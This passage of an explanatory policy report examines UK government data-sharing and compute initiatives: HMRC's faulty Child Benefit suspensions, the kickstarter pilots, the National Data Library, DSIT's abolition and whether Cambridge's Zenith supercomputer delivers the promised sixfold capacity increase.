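Whether the reuse is fair depends on what else officials may do with the data. Few people would object if it could only lead to a discount, but the Digital Economy Act also allows much of the same information to support a criminal investigation. People who fear that may avoid giving public bodies accurate details. Some households would also lose money. Under the hypothetical income-and-use rule in the energy example, 20 fuel-poor households in every 1,000 would lose a payment they now receive. The greater number who gain might justify the reuse, but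 officials could not honestly say it was in those 20 households' interest.

The claim that officials can correct mistakes is the weakest part of the argument. HMRC put it to the test in 2025.

### The Child Benefit suspensions

About 6.9 million families receive Child Benefit. Parents who move abroad generally lose their entitlement, but some never tell HMRC. In 2024-25 HMRC lost an estimated £270 million, or 2% of Child Benefit spending, to fraud and error of all kinds. It used powers in the Digital Economy Act to have its claimant records matched with Home Office travel data, according to *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog.

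HMRC knew the travel data had faults. For example, it showed that someone had intended to fly, not necessarily that they had gone. In a pilot between March and December 2024, experienced staff therefore checked payroll records before contacting anyone. HMRC did not contact families if a parent was still working in Britain, which removed 12% of the matches. Of the matches HMRC investigated, 54% involved ineligible claimants, and it estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in wrong payments.

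When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, it could not get the experienced staff it had planned to use, so it brought in temporary staff. It decided that the payroll check was too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. The Home Office searched five years of travel records instead of one. For travel to most European countries, HMRC also sent people a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. As in the pilot, it stopped payments before asking for evidence.

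By October HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries. Some families had flown out of Belfast and come home through Dublin and across the land border, so the data showed them leaving but not returning. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* quotes a warning that even a short suspension could cause a poor household to miss rent or fall into debt.

The National Audit Office found that 38% of the cases investigated in the expanded scheme were ineligible. In 59%, HMRC either confirmed that the claimant was eligible or dropped the case after a payroll check. HMRC thinks the success rate fell because it later let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents. If so, some of the people it cleared may not have been entitled to the money.

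Counts of the families wrongly affected vary. In January 2026 HMRC told MPs it had restored about 17,000 payments, as reported in Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*. HMRC corrected its figures in March, and Beyond The Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) puts the number of incorrect claims at 9,600 out of 23,800, or 40%. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* says over 8,000 eligible claimants had their payments suspended without warning. On 26 January, the day the government announced the kickstarters, a minister admitted in Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit* (2026) that HMRC could not fully separate the people it had cleared using payroll data from those who had sent in proof.

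HMRC corrected many of its mistakes fairly quickly. Within two to four weeks of the problems emerging, it had begun checking payroll records again, restored some payments automatically, apologised and given people more time to reply. It had completed 76% of the enquiries into eligible claims by mid-November and 93% by the end of December. But some eligible parents waited months for a decision, and HMRC could not tell the auditors how long it took on average to restore a payment. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about £63 each. HMRC pointed out that complaints and compensation had both remained low, though this may partly be because people who had just completed a 14-page form were reluctant to fill in another.

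The scheme also saved an estimated £60 million, and the auditors want HMRC to keep trying new methods. HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with only 50 new cases a week. It now checks payroll first, gives claimants a month to provide evidence before stopping any money, and excludes Northern Ireland residents who travel to Ireland.

### Safeguards and their limits

HMRC had a legal gateway, had run the pilot the Act required, and had approval from a review board co-chaired by the Cabinet Office and the Treasury. None of this prevented the suspensions, because HMRC did not have to tell the board it was dropping the payroll check. No single official was in charge of the scheme, and staff made the important decisions without a formal risk assessment. A better rule would require fresh approval whenever a department removes a check or widens the data it uses.

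The penalties for unlawful disclosure would not have helped the Child Benefit families either, because HMRC had authorised the use of data that harmed them. The penalties are still important for deterring leaks, particularly as a parliamentary committee has criticised the government's data security. The new rights over automated decisions might not have covered the families, since they apply only when no person is meaningfully involved, and HMRC had staff working on the enquiries.

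The energy project should do less damage if it only adds people to a scheme. A false match might give £150 to the wrong household, which wastes money but leaves nobody without food. The risk grows if ministers use the combined data to remove the discount from current recipients. They could reduce that risk by warning people first and continuing to pay until someone has checked the case, as HMRC now does with Child Benefit.

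Missed households are a harder problem. Parents who lost Child Benefit noticed when the money stopped, and more than 22,500 calls to HMRC followed, but a family left off a list of fuel-poor households would see no such change. Whatever threshold it chooses, DESNZ would need to keep an application route open for people the matching misses and check a sample of the households it did not select. It should also publish error rates for different groups, such as tenants and people who have recently moved.

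An opt-out would answer part of the objection about consent. It makes little sense for fraud checks, because the people committing fraud would use it, but someone who opts out of an energy discount mostly harms only themselves. The opt-out would achieve little if officials announced it only in a privacy notice that hardly anyone reads. Ministers could also promise not to use the project's data to investigate the people the project is meant to help, and write that into the sharing agreements. Officials would then sometimes have to ignore evidence of fraud, which the Treasury might not accept.

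Existing oversight is fairly light. DSIT's memorandum provides for an annual assessment of these powers, which goes to a minister, and the September regulations do not require a formal review. Citizens can learn from the register of sharing agreements that departments are exchanging data, but not how often those departments get someone's circumstances wrong.

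## What became of the projects and the National Data Library

In January 2026 the government presented all five kickstarters as tests. A trial is a good way to find out how often combined records get people's circumstances wrong, but by early December the government had released few results. By then the National Data Library, the programme behind the kickstarters, had become a website for finding public data.

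### Pilots, services and infrastructure

A pilot tests an idea on a small scale. A service is something people can rely on, so it needs permanent staff, a budget and someone to deal with complaints. Data infrastructure consists of the things many services share, such as common identifiers, technical standards and rules on who may see which records.

For energy bills, a pilot might match records for 5,000 homes in one town and check the results. A service would credit the discount to the right accounts every winter. The infrastructure would include a property number that councils, suppliers and DWP all used in the same way, and other services could keep using it even if ministers scrapped the discount.

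British officials call the gradual move from pilot to service "test, learn, grow". A team tries an idea with a small group, changes it in response to the results and expands it only if it works, so failures stay small. But people learn something from almost any trial, so a team that has not decided in advance what would count as failure can always report that it learned a lot. The government did not use the slogan in its January documents on the kickstarters, but it described the projects similarly, as ways to test ideas and draw lessons.

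### How to tell whether a kickstarter worked

A good test needs four things:

- a baseline, which records how things stood before the trial
- a measure of success, chosen before anyone sees the results
- a stopping rule, which sets out what result would make the team end or redesign the project
- published findings, including disappointing ones.

The energy project had a baseline available, because DESNZ already estimated that the Warm Home Discount reached 45% of fuel-poor households and had a hit rate of 27%. The team could have aimed to reach 60% without lowering the hit rate, and promised to stop if more than 5% of its matches were wrong.

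It would also have needed to check enough matches to apply that rule. If staff checked 400 at random and found 20 errors, the measured error rate would be 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 7%. Checking 2,000 would narrow the range to roughly 4% to 6%.

In its January update, the UK government described the size of the problems but gave no baseline, measure of success, stopping rule or reporting date for any of the five trials. Officials may have had all of these in internal plans, but keeping them private makes it easier to pick whichever result looks best at the end.

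The projects had reached very different stages by early December:

| Project | Known progress | Findings made public |
|---|---|---|
| Energy bills | Ministers still described it as future work in September | None found |
| Health administration | Small text-message trial and related research, both before the launch | General lessons, no measured effect |
| Adult social care | Working test version for care providers and councils | No evaluation found |
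| Legal data | First phase finished in April | Early evidence of better AI answers, no scores |
| Weather data | None found since January | None found |

The related health research was on how to help people with a long-term condition find or keep a job. A week before the kickstarters launched, the government told Parliament it had finished this work, according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 19th January 2026* (2026). The research helped lead to a new unit that would redesign such services across the public sector. Setting up the unit is a practical step, but it does not show whether people have had fewer forms to fill in.

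The legal and social care projects have made the most visible progress, and neither needs to combine named people's records. The energy project does, and DESNZ could not use the main data-sharing power until September. But legal obstacles cannot fully explain the difference in progress, because the weather project needs no personal data and appears to have reported nothing.

Ten months is also a short time for work of this kind. The social care service took sixteen months to get from its alpha assessment to its first outside users. The energy project's lack of results is therefore only weak evidence that it failed, but it gives ministers no reason to expand the project.

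### Three ideas of a library

In July 2024 the new government told Parliament that the National Data Library would make public sector data easier to access, improve public services, support research and help the economy grow. That answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Research* (2024), did not define the library, and outsiders and officials had at least three different ideas of what it would be.

One idea for the National Data Library was to give researchers a secure way to study linked records. *Governing in the Age of AI*, from the Tony Blair Institute think tank, proposed a single route to linked datasets that would replace slow, one-off approvals without moving all the data to one place. In January 2026, DARE UK, a programme for research with sensitive data, still hoped the library would become a long-term national resource for such work.

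The Entrepreneurs Network's *Data with Destiny* recommended that a single central committee have the authority to decide every request for data, and do so within two weeks. "National Data Librarians" inside departments would help applicants deal with the officials responsible for the data.

The third was a well-kept catalogue. Experts at a government roundtable in October 2024 suggested selecting and organising datasets on particular subjects, though they also wanted the library to link important data. According to notes the government later published, they advised starting small and reusing what already existed. They also warned that departments would need compensation for cleaning up their data.

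So far, the government has built the catalogue. On 5 June 2026 it renamed data.gov.uk, the public data website it had run since 2010, as the National Data Library. GDS had begun rebuilding the site earlier in the year. Data in government's *What’s changing on data.gov.uk and why* (2026) attributes the old site's poor condition to years of underinvestment and describes the first improvements, including themed collections of useful datasets and a manual of official guidance on data.

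Ian Murray, the digital minister, acknowledged how modest the library was, telling the journalist James O'Malley that it was "essentially the top skin for what we've already got" (*We finally (sort of) know what the National Data Library is*). Murray hoped it would eventually also help researchers use anonymised data, give people more benefit from their own records, and help professionals such as social workers target support.

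None of that is a firm commitment. In its October roadmap, the National Data Library (2026) says it does not currently plan to host data, provide tools for exchanging it, replace specialist services or require public bodies to follow its standards. Helping users with data "beyond open data" is a long-term aim. A separate system, the Health Data Research Service, is planned for health records.

Starting with the website was sensible, because few people would have trusted a library full of dead links. The harder problem is getting other public bodies to cooperate. O'Malley notes that GDS succeeded in the early 2010s partly because it could block other departments' digital spending, and argues that the library team needs similar power over data. Murray preferred "more carrot than stick", arguing that better data would save departments money.

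For many datasets, the savings will go to organisations other than the one that prepares the data. If a council spends £50,000 tidying its property records, for example, most of the benefit may go to energy suppliers and central departments. Durkee and colleagues, who work on data at GDS, acknowledge that organisations focused on their own services find it difficult to invest in data that mainly helps others. Unless the government pays for such work or requires it, the library will probably get the data that is easiest to publish rather than the data people need most.

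### A launch date that is a year out

The GOV.UK page *National Data Library Expert Advisory Group* (2026) dates the library's launch to June 2025, which is almost certainly a mistake. On 10 July 2025 a minister told Parliament that the library "remains under policy development", according to Parallel Parliament's *Research* (2025). The advisory group began work that September to help design the library. Wray reported the launch on 11 June 2026.

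The writer may have mistyped the date or confused the launch with the library's funding. DSIT announced that funding in June 2025, according to the government's roadmap page *Platforms to share and use data*.

### Eighty collections and 60,000 dead links

In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many datasets the National Data Library had made available to accredited researchers and to commercial developers, and how long they typically waited for access. These questions would suit a secure research library, but the reply described the library as a catalogue.

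Stephanie Peacock, answering for the culture department, said the team had added over 80 collection pages and that the site listed over 46,000 other datasets. Anyone can open most of them immediately. According to UK Parliament's *Research* (2026), when a dataset needs a licence, the library directs the user to its publisher and does not track what happens next. The government therefore cannot use the library to find out how long researchers wait for restricted data.

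Public bodies had been listing their data on the site for years before the launch, and when GDS tested the site's links in June, the test already covered 51,203 datasets. The launch therefore did not add 46,000 datasets, but the collection pages are new. Each explains what a set of data covers, who publishes it and how to get it, which could save a newcomer a lot of searching.

*The National Data Library* (Lanman and Panayotova, 2026) reports that the team ran automated tests on 250,260 links in June and found possible errors in 89,217. About half of these were fairly clear failures, such as a missing page. The rest were uncertain, since a website may block an automated test but open normally for a person. The team contacted publishers, retested some links in a real browser and checked others by hand.

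By November the team had removed 60,818 broken links and repaired others, and the share of links that were broken had fallen from over 30% to about 7%. Broken links had been users' most common complaint.

Most of the improvement, however, came from deleting dead links, which does not restore the data. Suppose a catalogue has 100 links and 30 are broken. If staff delete 25 of the broken links, the broken share falls from 30% to about 7% (5 of 75), but users can still open only the same 70 files.

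In March the team also found that many listed datasets had not been updated for years, and that some came from organisations that no longer existed. About 80% of listings come through "harvesters", programs that copy entries from other websites. Lanman and Panayotova write that the current harvesters cannot always show accurately when a dataset was created or updated, and that the team has started redesigning them.

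The website had some of what the five projects lacked. The team measured the problem, explained its method and published the result. It also surveyed users before the changes and did more research six months later. The roadmap says people find the new collections a useful starting point, but includes no scores.

These figures do not measure how well public services work together. The library links to open data and does not hold people's benefit or medical records, so patients would still have to repeat their details even if every link in its catalogue worked.

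### The Early Years project

On the day it launched the library, the government also announced a sixth kickstarter, which does aim to connect services. It began with Leeds, Hammersmith and Fulham in London, and councils in the Liverpool City Region. According to the press release, *Faster support for children to get school ready*, it would explore how to let health visitors, nurseries and other professionals see one another's information about a child.

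A health visitor might notice at a check-up that a two-year-old says very few words, and write it on a paper form. A year later, a nursery worker might notice that the same boy avoids talking to other children. Either observation could seem minor alone, but together they might lead to speech therapy before he starts school.

Any system that does this has to match records accurately, and twins would be hard to tell apart because they usually share a surname, birth date, address and doctor. A program that relied on those details could attach one twin's speech assessment to the other's record, so that one child missed out on help and the other got an appointment he didn't need. The system would have to use a personal identifier, such as the NHS number, which nurseries may not have.

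The project is only loosely connected to the library. The library's early years statistics could show a council where few children are ready for school, but not which children need help. The government said at the launch that the library held only "non-personal, aggregated data", so any exchange of children's records would have to happen elsewhere.

The Early Years project at least has a national target. The government wants 75% of five-year-olds to reach a "good level of development" by 2028, up from 67.7%. Murray described the same target to O'Malley as cutting the share of children without basic skills from about a third to 25%.

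It is not a good measure of this project. The government is also spending almost £1 billion on up to 1,000 family hubs, so if results improve in Leeds, the hubs may be the cause. A child who turned two in June 2026 will not start school until September 2028, and teachers will not assess that child until the end of the first school year, which is after the government's deadline.

The team could learn something much sooner by recording how many children with a possible problem get help and how long they wait, and comparing both figures with those of similar councils outside the project. The government has not published a plan to do this. In September, three months after the launch, Durkee and colleagues still described the project as "exploring" how to connect the information.

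### The break-up of DSIT

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and soon confirmed that DSIT would close. In its fact sheet of 22 July, the Cabinet Office set out where most of the department's work would go:

- GDS moved to the culture department, which became the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport and also took over digital identity policy from the Cabinet Office.
- AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector, and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models, moved to the Cabinet Office.
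- Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

The Cabinet Office did not mention research computing. City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’* reports that UKRI, which helped to pay for the Cambridge expansion, was moving to the business department. That department is therefore the most likely to take on the supercomputers too, although the Cabinet Office could also claim an interest because the machines are part of the government's AI strategy.

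The government argued that technology is not a separate sector, and that the people responsible for it should work where they can have the most direct effect. The Institute for Government, a think tank, saw an advantage in having one department consider AI alongside digital services and technology infrastructure, and thought Burnham should have given DSIT more backing instead of abolishing it. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the committee of MPs that oversaw DSIT, warned that the departments taking on DSIT's work might lack the capacity to do it well (Trendall, 2026, *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*).

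The weather project was supposed to combine Met Office data, AI tools and supercomputer time, but GDS, the officials in charge of AI strategy and UKRI now answer to three different departments. Three ministers may now have to resolve a disagreement that one could have settled. GDS, which was part of the Cabinet Office until the 2024 election, has moved departments twice in about two years.

There is little sign so far that the break-up delayed the kickstarters. The energy and weather projects had no published results before July either. The clearest harm is the legal confusion over data-sharing powers, which Parliament gave to DSIT by name after GDS had left the department.

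The library's advisory group closed in September. Its members had joined for twelve months the previous September, so the government may have let it end on schedule. The group could not make decisions, but its members included people with long experience of sensitive data, such as Ben Goldacre of Oxford University, who could challenge officials' plans. The Government Chief Data Officer in the culture department is now responsible for the library and is expected to consult outside advisers and data chiefs from across government.

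### What MPs asked for

Two days before the library launched, Onwurah's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee criticised the government's wider digital plans. Its report, *Rewiring the state* (2026), concludes that ministers had a vision of a "truly digital state" but no clear plan for achieving it. The committee thought the government's digital roadmap should have included overall measures of progress. It also said that hype, such as the claimed £45 billion a year in productivity savings, encouraged civil servants to believe they would be rewarded for optimism instead of results.

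The government's reply was mixed, by the committee's account in UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026):

| Committee's concern | Government's reply |
|---|---|
| Poor information on digital spending | Its financial systems cannot produce annual figures for each department, but it will consider improvements "over time" |
| Unclear leadership of digital work | It did not engage with the proposal for a chief digital officer at the top rank of the civil service |
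| Weak information security | It declined to name the bodies that had not adopted basic data practices |
| Old and insecure computer systems | It will publish an action plan for a dedicated taskforce by the end of 2026 |
| Dependence on a few large suppliers | It will develop a strategy to reduce it |

The government gave its firmest commitments on suppliers and old computer systems. These matter to the kickstarters because a benefits system that cannot answer automatic queries will hold up any project that depends on it. The government's reply on spending leaves a basic problem unresolved. The public sector spends over £26 billion a year on digital technology, and if the government cannot say how much of that each department spends on changing its services, MPs will struggle to judge whether small projects like the kickstarters are good value.

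Onwurah has asked the government to reconsider its reply and argues that abolishing DSIT has made it even less clear who is responsible for digital reform.

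## What the sixfold increase at Cambridge measures

The supercomputer was the one part of the January announcement with both a number and a deadline, so it should be the easiest to check. But the government did not explain what it was multiplying by six. "Capacity" could mean any of these:

- the number of GPUs, the chips that do most of the work
- peak speed, the fastest rate the chips could reach in theory
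- measured speed, the rate a machine achieves on a standard test
- memory, which limits the size of the AI model or simulation that a chip can hold
- user hours, the amount of time researchers can book.

A new machine can be much better on one of these measures and worse on another. For example, Zenith, the new supercomputer, is faster than Dawn on the standard test but almost certainly has fewer GPUs.

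### Two separate machines

Cambridge bought a second supercomputer, with its own login system and chips from a different manufacturer than the first, DAWN. Ministers tended to describe the purchase as an upgrade. In a written answer of 16 February 2026, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Baroness Lloyd said the money would "expand Cambridge's DAWN supercomputer sixfold".

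Dawn dates from 2023. Data Center Dynamics reports that it has 256 Dell servers containing 1,024 Intel Data Center GPU Max 1550 chips, each with up to 128 gigabytes of memory.

Zenith uses AMD's newer MI355X. Each server, or node, has eight of these GPUs and two ordinary processors with 64 cores each, according to the University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide*. Each GPU has 288 GiB of memory, more than twice as much as one of Dawn's. (A GiB is a gigabyte counted in powers of two, and is about 7% larger than the ordinary kind.)

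The extra memory helps with large models. A language model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up about 200 gigabytes if each parameter uses 16 bits. It would fit on one Zenith GPU, but Dawn would have to split it between two, which would spend time passing results back and forth.

Zenith may also be easier to use than Dawn. PyTorch, a popular program for building AI models, treats AMD's GPUs the same way as Nvidia's, so most code written for Nvidia chips runs on Zenith without changes. Such code usually needs some adjustments to run on Dawn's Intel chips.

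### How many GPUs Zenith has

Cambridge launched Zenith without revealing its precise specifications, as BeBeez's *Cambridge University launches £36m Zenith supercomputer* (2026) noted. The best evidence of these comes from TOP500 (2026), a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers.

The June 2026 TOP500 list includes a new Dell machine at the University of Cambridge. The entry does not use the name Zenith, but the chips match. It lists 156,672 cores, including the small processing blocks inside each GPU. An MI355X has 256 of these blocks, so a node with 128 CPU cores and eight GPUs has 128 + (8 × 256) = 2,176 cores. Dividing the total by 2,176 gives exactly 72 nodes, or 576 GPUs.

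The size of the problem in the speed test is also strong evidence that the test used 576 GPUs. TOP500 uses Linpack, which times how long a computer takes to solve a huge set of simultaneous equations. Zenith solved 4,644,864 equations with the same number of unknowns. Each equation has a coefficient for each unknown, and each coefficient takes up 8 bytes, so the problem fills 4,644,864² × 8 bytes, or about 173 terabytes. Testers usually choose the largest problem that will fit in memory, and 576 MI355X GPUs have about 178 terabytes. Solving the equations requires roughly ⅔ × 4,644,864³ calculations, which would have taken Zenith about 32 minutes.

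Zenith could have more GPUs than it used in the test. Cambridge also runs Sunrise, a similar machine for fusion research. *SUNRISE*, a UK Atomic Energy Authority page, lists 672 GPUs for that machine, but the TOP500 list shows it with the same number of cores as Zenith, so 96 of its GPUs apparently weren't used in its test.

Zenith's price suggests that it is not much bigger than its entry implies. Sunrise cost £45 million, including a separate cluster of Intel processors. At Sunrise's cost per GPU, the £36 million for Zenith would buy about 540 GPUs. This is a rough check, because the two budgets may cover different things.

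### Why speed depends on precision

Engineers measure a supercomputer's speed in petaflops, each a thousand trillion calculations per second, or exaflops, each a million trillion. A speed in either unit is hard to interpret without the precision, the number of bits the computer uses for each number. A 64-bit number holds about 16 significant digits, a 16-bit number about three, and an 8-bit number one or two.

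Scientists often use 64-bit numbers in climate simulations because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. AI models tolerate less precise arithmetic because their answers depend on billions of parameters, few of which matter much individually. Numbers with fewer bits need less circuitry and memory, so a chip can process many more of them at once.

Lux, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, has more than 4,000 MI355X GPUs, the same chip that Zenith uses. Its peak speed is 317 petaflops at 64-bit precision, 20 exaflops at 8-bit and 40 exaflops at 4-bit. The 4-bit figure is about 126 times the 64-bit figure for the same hardware.

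Chipmakers can double their figures again by assuming "sparsity". If two of every four numbers in part of a model are zero, some chips can skip them, and the maker counts the skipped calculations as if the chip had done them. Neowin's *DAWN supercomputer to get sixfold processing increase with AMD MI355X chips* lists the MI355X at 10.1 petaflops at 8-bit precision, while Oak Ridge's figures imply only about 5. The higher figure includes sparsity, which doesn't help researchers whose models lack zeros in the right places.

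### Six times what?

The table compares Dawn with the 576 GPUs in Zenith's TOP500 entry. The 64-bit speeds come from TOP500, which lists *Dawn* at 19.46 petaflops measured and 53.85 at peak. Intel rates each of Dawn's GPUs at about 0.84 petaflops at 16-bit and twice that at 8-bit, though the 8-bit figure is for whole-number calculations. AMD's equivalent ratings for the MI355X, without sparsity, are about 2.5 petaflops at 16-bit and 5 at 8-bit.

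| Measure | Dawn | Zenith | Zenith compared with Dawn | Both compared with Dawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 1,024 | 576 | 0.56 times | 1.56 times |
| Total GPU memory | 131,000 GiB | 166,000 GiB | 1.3 times | 2.3 times |
| GPU hours in a year | 9.0 million | 5.0 million | 0.56 times | 1.56 times |
| Measured speed, 64-bit | 19.46 petaflops | 34.77 petaflops | 1.79 times | 2.79 times |
| Peak speed, 64-bit | 53.85 petaflops | 46.16 petaflops | 0.86 times | 1.86 times |
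| Peak speed, 16-bit | 0.86 exaflops | 1.45 exaflops | 1.7 times | 2.7 times |
| Peak speed, 8-bit | 1.7 exaflops | 2.9 exaflops | 1.7 times | 2.7 times |
| Peak speed, 8-bit, with sparsity on Zenith | 1.7 exaflops | 5.8 exaflops | 3.4 times | 4.4 times |

None of these measures shows a sixfold increase. The last column is the fairer test of the government's promise, because the promise was to raise capacity at Cambridge as a whole and Dawn is still running. Cambridge University Hospitals reported that Zenith "replaces" Dawn, but the University of Cambridge's *Dawn* page lists both as part of the AI Research Resource (AIRR). If Cambridge did switch Dawn off, the increase would be even smaller.

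Even if Zenith had 672 GPUs, like Sunrise, the highest ratio in the table would rise only from 4.4 to 4.9. Zenith would need about 850 GPUs for that ratio to reach six.

Dawn has the higher theoretical peak speed at 64-bit precision, but Zenith is faster on the Linpack benchmark, where it reached 75% of its peak and Dawn reached only 36%. Researchers running simulations care about the speed a machine delivers, so Zenith is the better computer for that work.

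Zenith may also get closer to its peak speed than Dawn does in AI work. If the difference were as large as it is on Linpack, Zenith would be about 3.5 times as fast as Dawn at 16-bit precision, and the two together about 4.5 times as fast. But results on one kind of calculation don't reliably predict results on another, and Dawn's score dates from 2023, when its software was new. The university could measure the difference by timing how long each machine takes to train the same model.

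The increase is smallest when measured in GPU hours available to users. A GPU hour is one GPU running for one hour, so a full Zenith node uses 192 of them in a day. Cambridge allocates time on Zenith in these units, but an hour on Zenith provides more computing than an hour on Dawn because each chip is faster. The table also counts every GPU as available all year, although every supercomputer loses some time to repairs and upgrades.

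### Where the six might come from

Baroness Lloyd gave no basis for the figure in her written answer. The University of Cambridge repeated the claim in an article adapted from the press release, also without explanation.

When Dawn was new, its backers promoted it as the fastest AI supercomputer in Britain. A footnote from Dell Technologies (2023) shows that this claim relied on the Cambridge laboratory's own comparison of theoretical peak 16-bit speeds. By that measure, the expansion is a 2.7-fold increase.

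Another possible basis for the sixfold figure is the "AI exaflop", a unit that publicity for the AIRR has used without defining it. insideHPC's *£225M HPE-NVIDIA ‘Isambard-AI’ Supercomputer Launched in UK* (2025) put Dawn and Isambard-AI, the Bristol machine, at 23 AI exaflops together. Data Center Dynamics gave Isambard-AI alone 21, but only 200 petaflops on Linpack. That leaves about two AI exaflops for Dawn, close to its 8-bit peak of 1.7. Isambard-AI's 21 exaflops work out at almost 3.9 petaflops for each of its 5,448 Nvidia chips, roughly Nvidia's 8-bit rating with sparsity. If officials had measured Zenith in the same way, they would have got a 4.4-fold increase.

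Comparing single chips does give a factor of six. With sparsity, one MI355X peaks at about 10.1 petaflops at 8-bit precision, against about 1.7 for one of Dawn's GPUs, and the ratio is the same at 16-bit. National Technology News' *University of Cambridge launches new supercomputer initiative with AMD and Dell* reported the companies' claim in similar terms, saying that Zenith's AMD chips "deliver six times the performance of its predecessor".

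This is the most likely explanation, though the match may be a coincidence. If it is right, the government applied a fact about one chip to the whole site. The sixfold claim would then be true of Zenith only if it had as many GPUs as Dawn, which has 1,024. At Sunrise's cost per GPU, that many would have cost about £69 million, nearly twice the budget.

For AI training, the most reasonable estimate of the increase is about 2.7 times, or about three times if Zenith has 672 GPUs. That is a substantial improvement for £36 million. The government could justify a higher figure by publishing Zenith's GPU count and the precision it used.

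### Sunrise is a different machine

Two new machines built by Cambridge's team appeared on the June TOP500 list, at 67th and 68th, with identical speeds. TOP500 lists the one at 67th as Sunrise, at Culham in Oxfordshire, where the UK Atomic Energy Authority has its main fusion research site. Some reports have mistakenly treated both machines as parts of Zenith.

The energy department paid for Sunrise, the authority owns it and Cambridge operates it. It is for fusion research, such as simulating the extremely hot gas inside a reactor, so it adds nothing to the AIRR's general capacity. AMD (2026) described it on 10 June as "being built now" and said it used the same Cambridge-designed architecture as Zenith.

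Dawn, Zenith and Sunrise together have 4.6 times Dawn's measured 64-bit speed and, on the most generous 8-bit measure, more than eight times its peak speed. Including Sunrise therefore would not produce a sixfold increase on either measure.

The UK Atomic Energy Authority's publicity for Sunrise has the same problem as the sixfold claim. It advertises "up to 6.76 exaflops" without giving the precision. Divided among 672 GPUs, that is about 10.1 petaflops each, so the figure must be for 4-bit arithmetic or for 8-bit arithmetic with sparsity. On Linpack, Sunrise reached 0.035 exaflops, nearly 200 times less.

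TOP500 published a newer list on 16 November. According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), the list had only 27 new systems, the fewest ever, and the same ten machines at the top. A change in rank would reveal little about Zenith anyway. Dawn fell from 40th in November 2023 to 111th in June 2026 with the same score, because other organisations bought faster machines.

### What the £36 million paid for

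DSIT's £16 million came through the AIRR, and UKRI's £20 million came through the National Compute Resource, which also pays for machines at Birmingham, Edinburgh and University College London. UKRI's *New national computing resources to open doors for researchers* says the whole programme's £76 million covers equipment and five years of expert service, up to 2031. Some of the combined £36 million therefore probably pays for staff and support instead of chips.

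The University of Cambridge's guide makes clear that Zenith is both the enlarged Dawn and the new National Compute Resource, although the January announcement could be read as funding two separate machines. The university asks researchers who publish results from Zenith to acknowledge grants from both programmes. Its guide also describes the AIRR as an initiative of the enlarged business department, which suggests that the AIRR moved there after the break-up of DSIT.

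The sixfold claim is harder to defend because the government said it would increase the AIRR's capacity at Cambridge, but more than half of Zenith's funding came from a different programme. If the two programmes divided Zenith's time in proportion to their funding, the AIRR would get 44% of it, the equivalent of 256 GPUs. Its capacity at Cambridge would then rise to about 1.75 times the old level at 16-bit precision, compared with 2.7 times if it had the whole machine. The programmes may not divide the time that way, and a researcher who needs a GPU may not care which programme provides it, but an official target for the AIRR shouldn't count another programme's hours.

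### Whether it arrived by spring

Cambridge's computing team described the launch as the result of 18 months of intense work, in the University of Cambridge's *Zenith* announcement. The project must therefore have begun around the end of 2024, more than a year before ministers announced the funding. Its progress in 2026 was as follows:

| Date in 2026 | Progress |
|---|---|
| 26 January | Government promises the extra capacity "by spring 2026" |
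| 22 April | Installation under way |
| 10 June | Official launch in Cambridge |
| 23 June | Zenith appears on the TOP500 list |
| August | Early access begins |
| October to December | Period planned for the start of full production |

Whether the launch met the deadline depends on the definition of spring. The Met Office defines spring as March to May, which would make the launch ten days late. Astronomical spring lasts until about 21 June, so by that definition the launch was on time.

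However, a launch event is a poor test of a promise to give researchers more computing power. The government had said more chips would "be available free of charge" to researchers and start-ups, but early access did not begin until August, which is summer on either definition. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* (2026), a guide for applicants, listed only Isambard-AI and Dawn when officials updated it on 4 June.

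At least one team had used Zenith for research by its launch in June, when only selected users had access. According to the University of Cambridge, Scott Hosking of the Alan Turing Institute, a national centre for AI research, told guests that retraining IceNet on Zenith had made it more accurate. IceNet is an AI system that forecasts Arctic sea ice months ahead.

Ministers should have been more careful, because the spring deadline for Cambridge was much more ambitious than the funders' timetable. UKRI expected its four new machines to be fully running "by 2026 to 2027", with at least two launching in summer 2026. The University of Edinburgh expected all four to be ready for researchers by autumn.

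A delay of a few months is not unusual for a machine of this kind. Installers have to connect the servers to cooling and high-speed networks, and engineers then need users to find faults that benchmarks miss. The guide to Zenith still listed one such problem in late November. A standard PyTorch tool for spreading training across GPUs worked only within one node, because communication between nodes failed. Users could get around this with other software, but a newcomer trying to train a large model might lose days before finding out.

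Full production does not appear to have begun by early December. Cambridge's guide still described the nodes as having entered early access in August and did not mention a later stage. The guide may have been out of date, and the university had planned to start full production by the end of December. Until full production begins, the hours in the comparison table are what Zenith could provide in a full year, and researchers have so far had only a fraction of them.

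## Who can use the new computing power, and the case for paying for it

Public compute is computing power that the government pays for and gives to researchers and firms, usually free of charge. Commercial data centres rent computing power to anyone who can pay. Departments also have computers that run public services, such as calculating Universal Credit payments. These hold records about named people and must work every day, whereas a research supercomputer can stop for repairs and its users expect to queue.

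Most of the country's computing power will always be private. DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the government's plan for public machines, projects that they will provide only a small share of the total.

### Applying for time on the AIRR

The enlarged business department now runs the AI Research Resource (AIRR) with UKRI. It has offered these main routes in 2026:

| Route | Intended users | Largest award |
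|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in universities, firms and other organisations | 10,000 GPU hours over three months |
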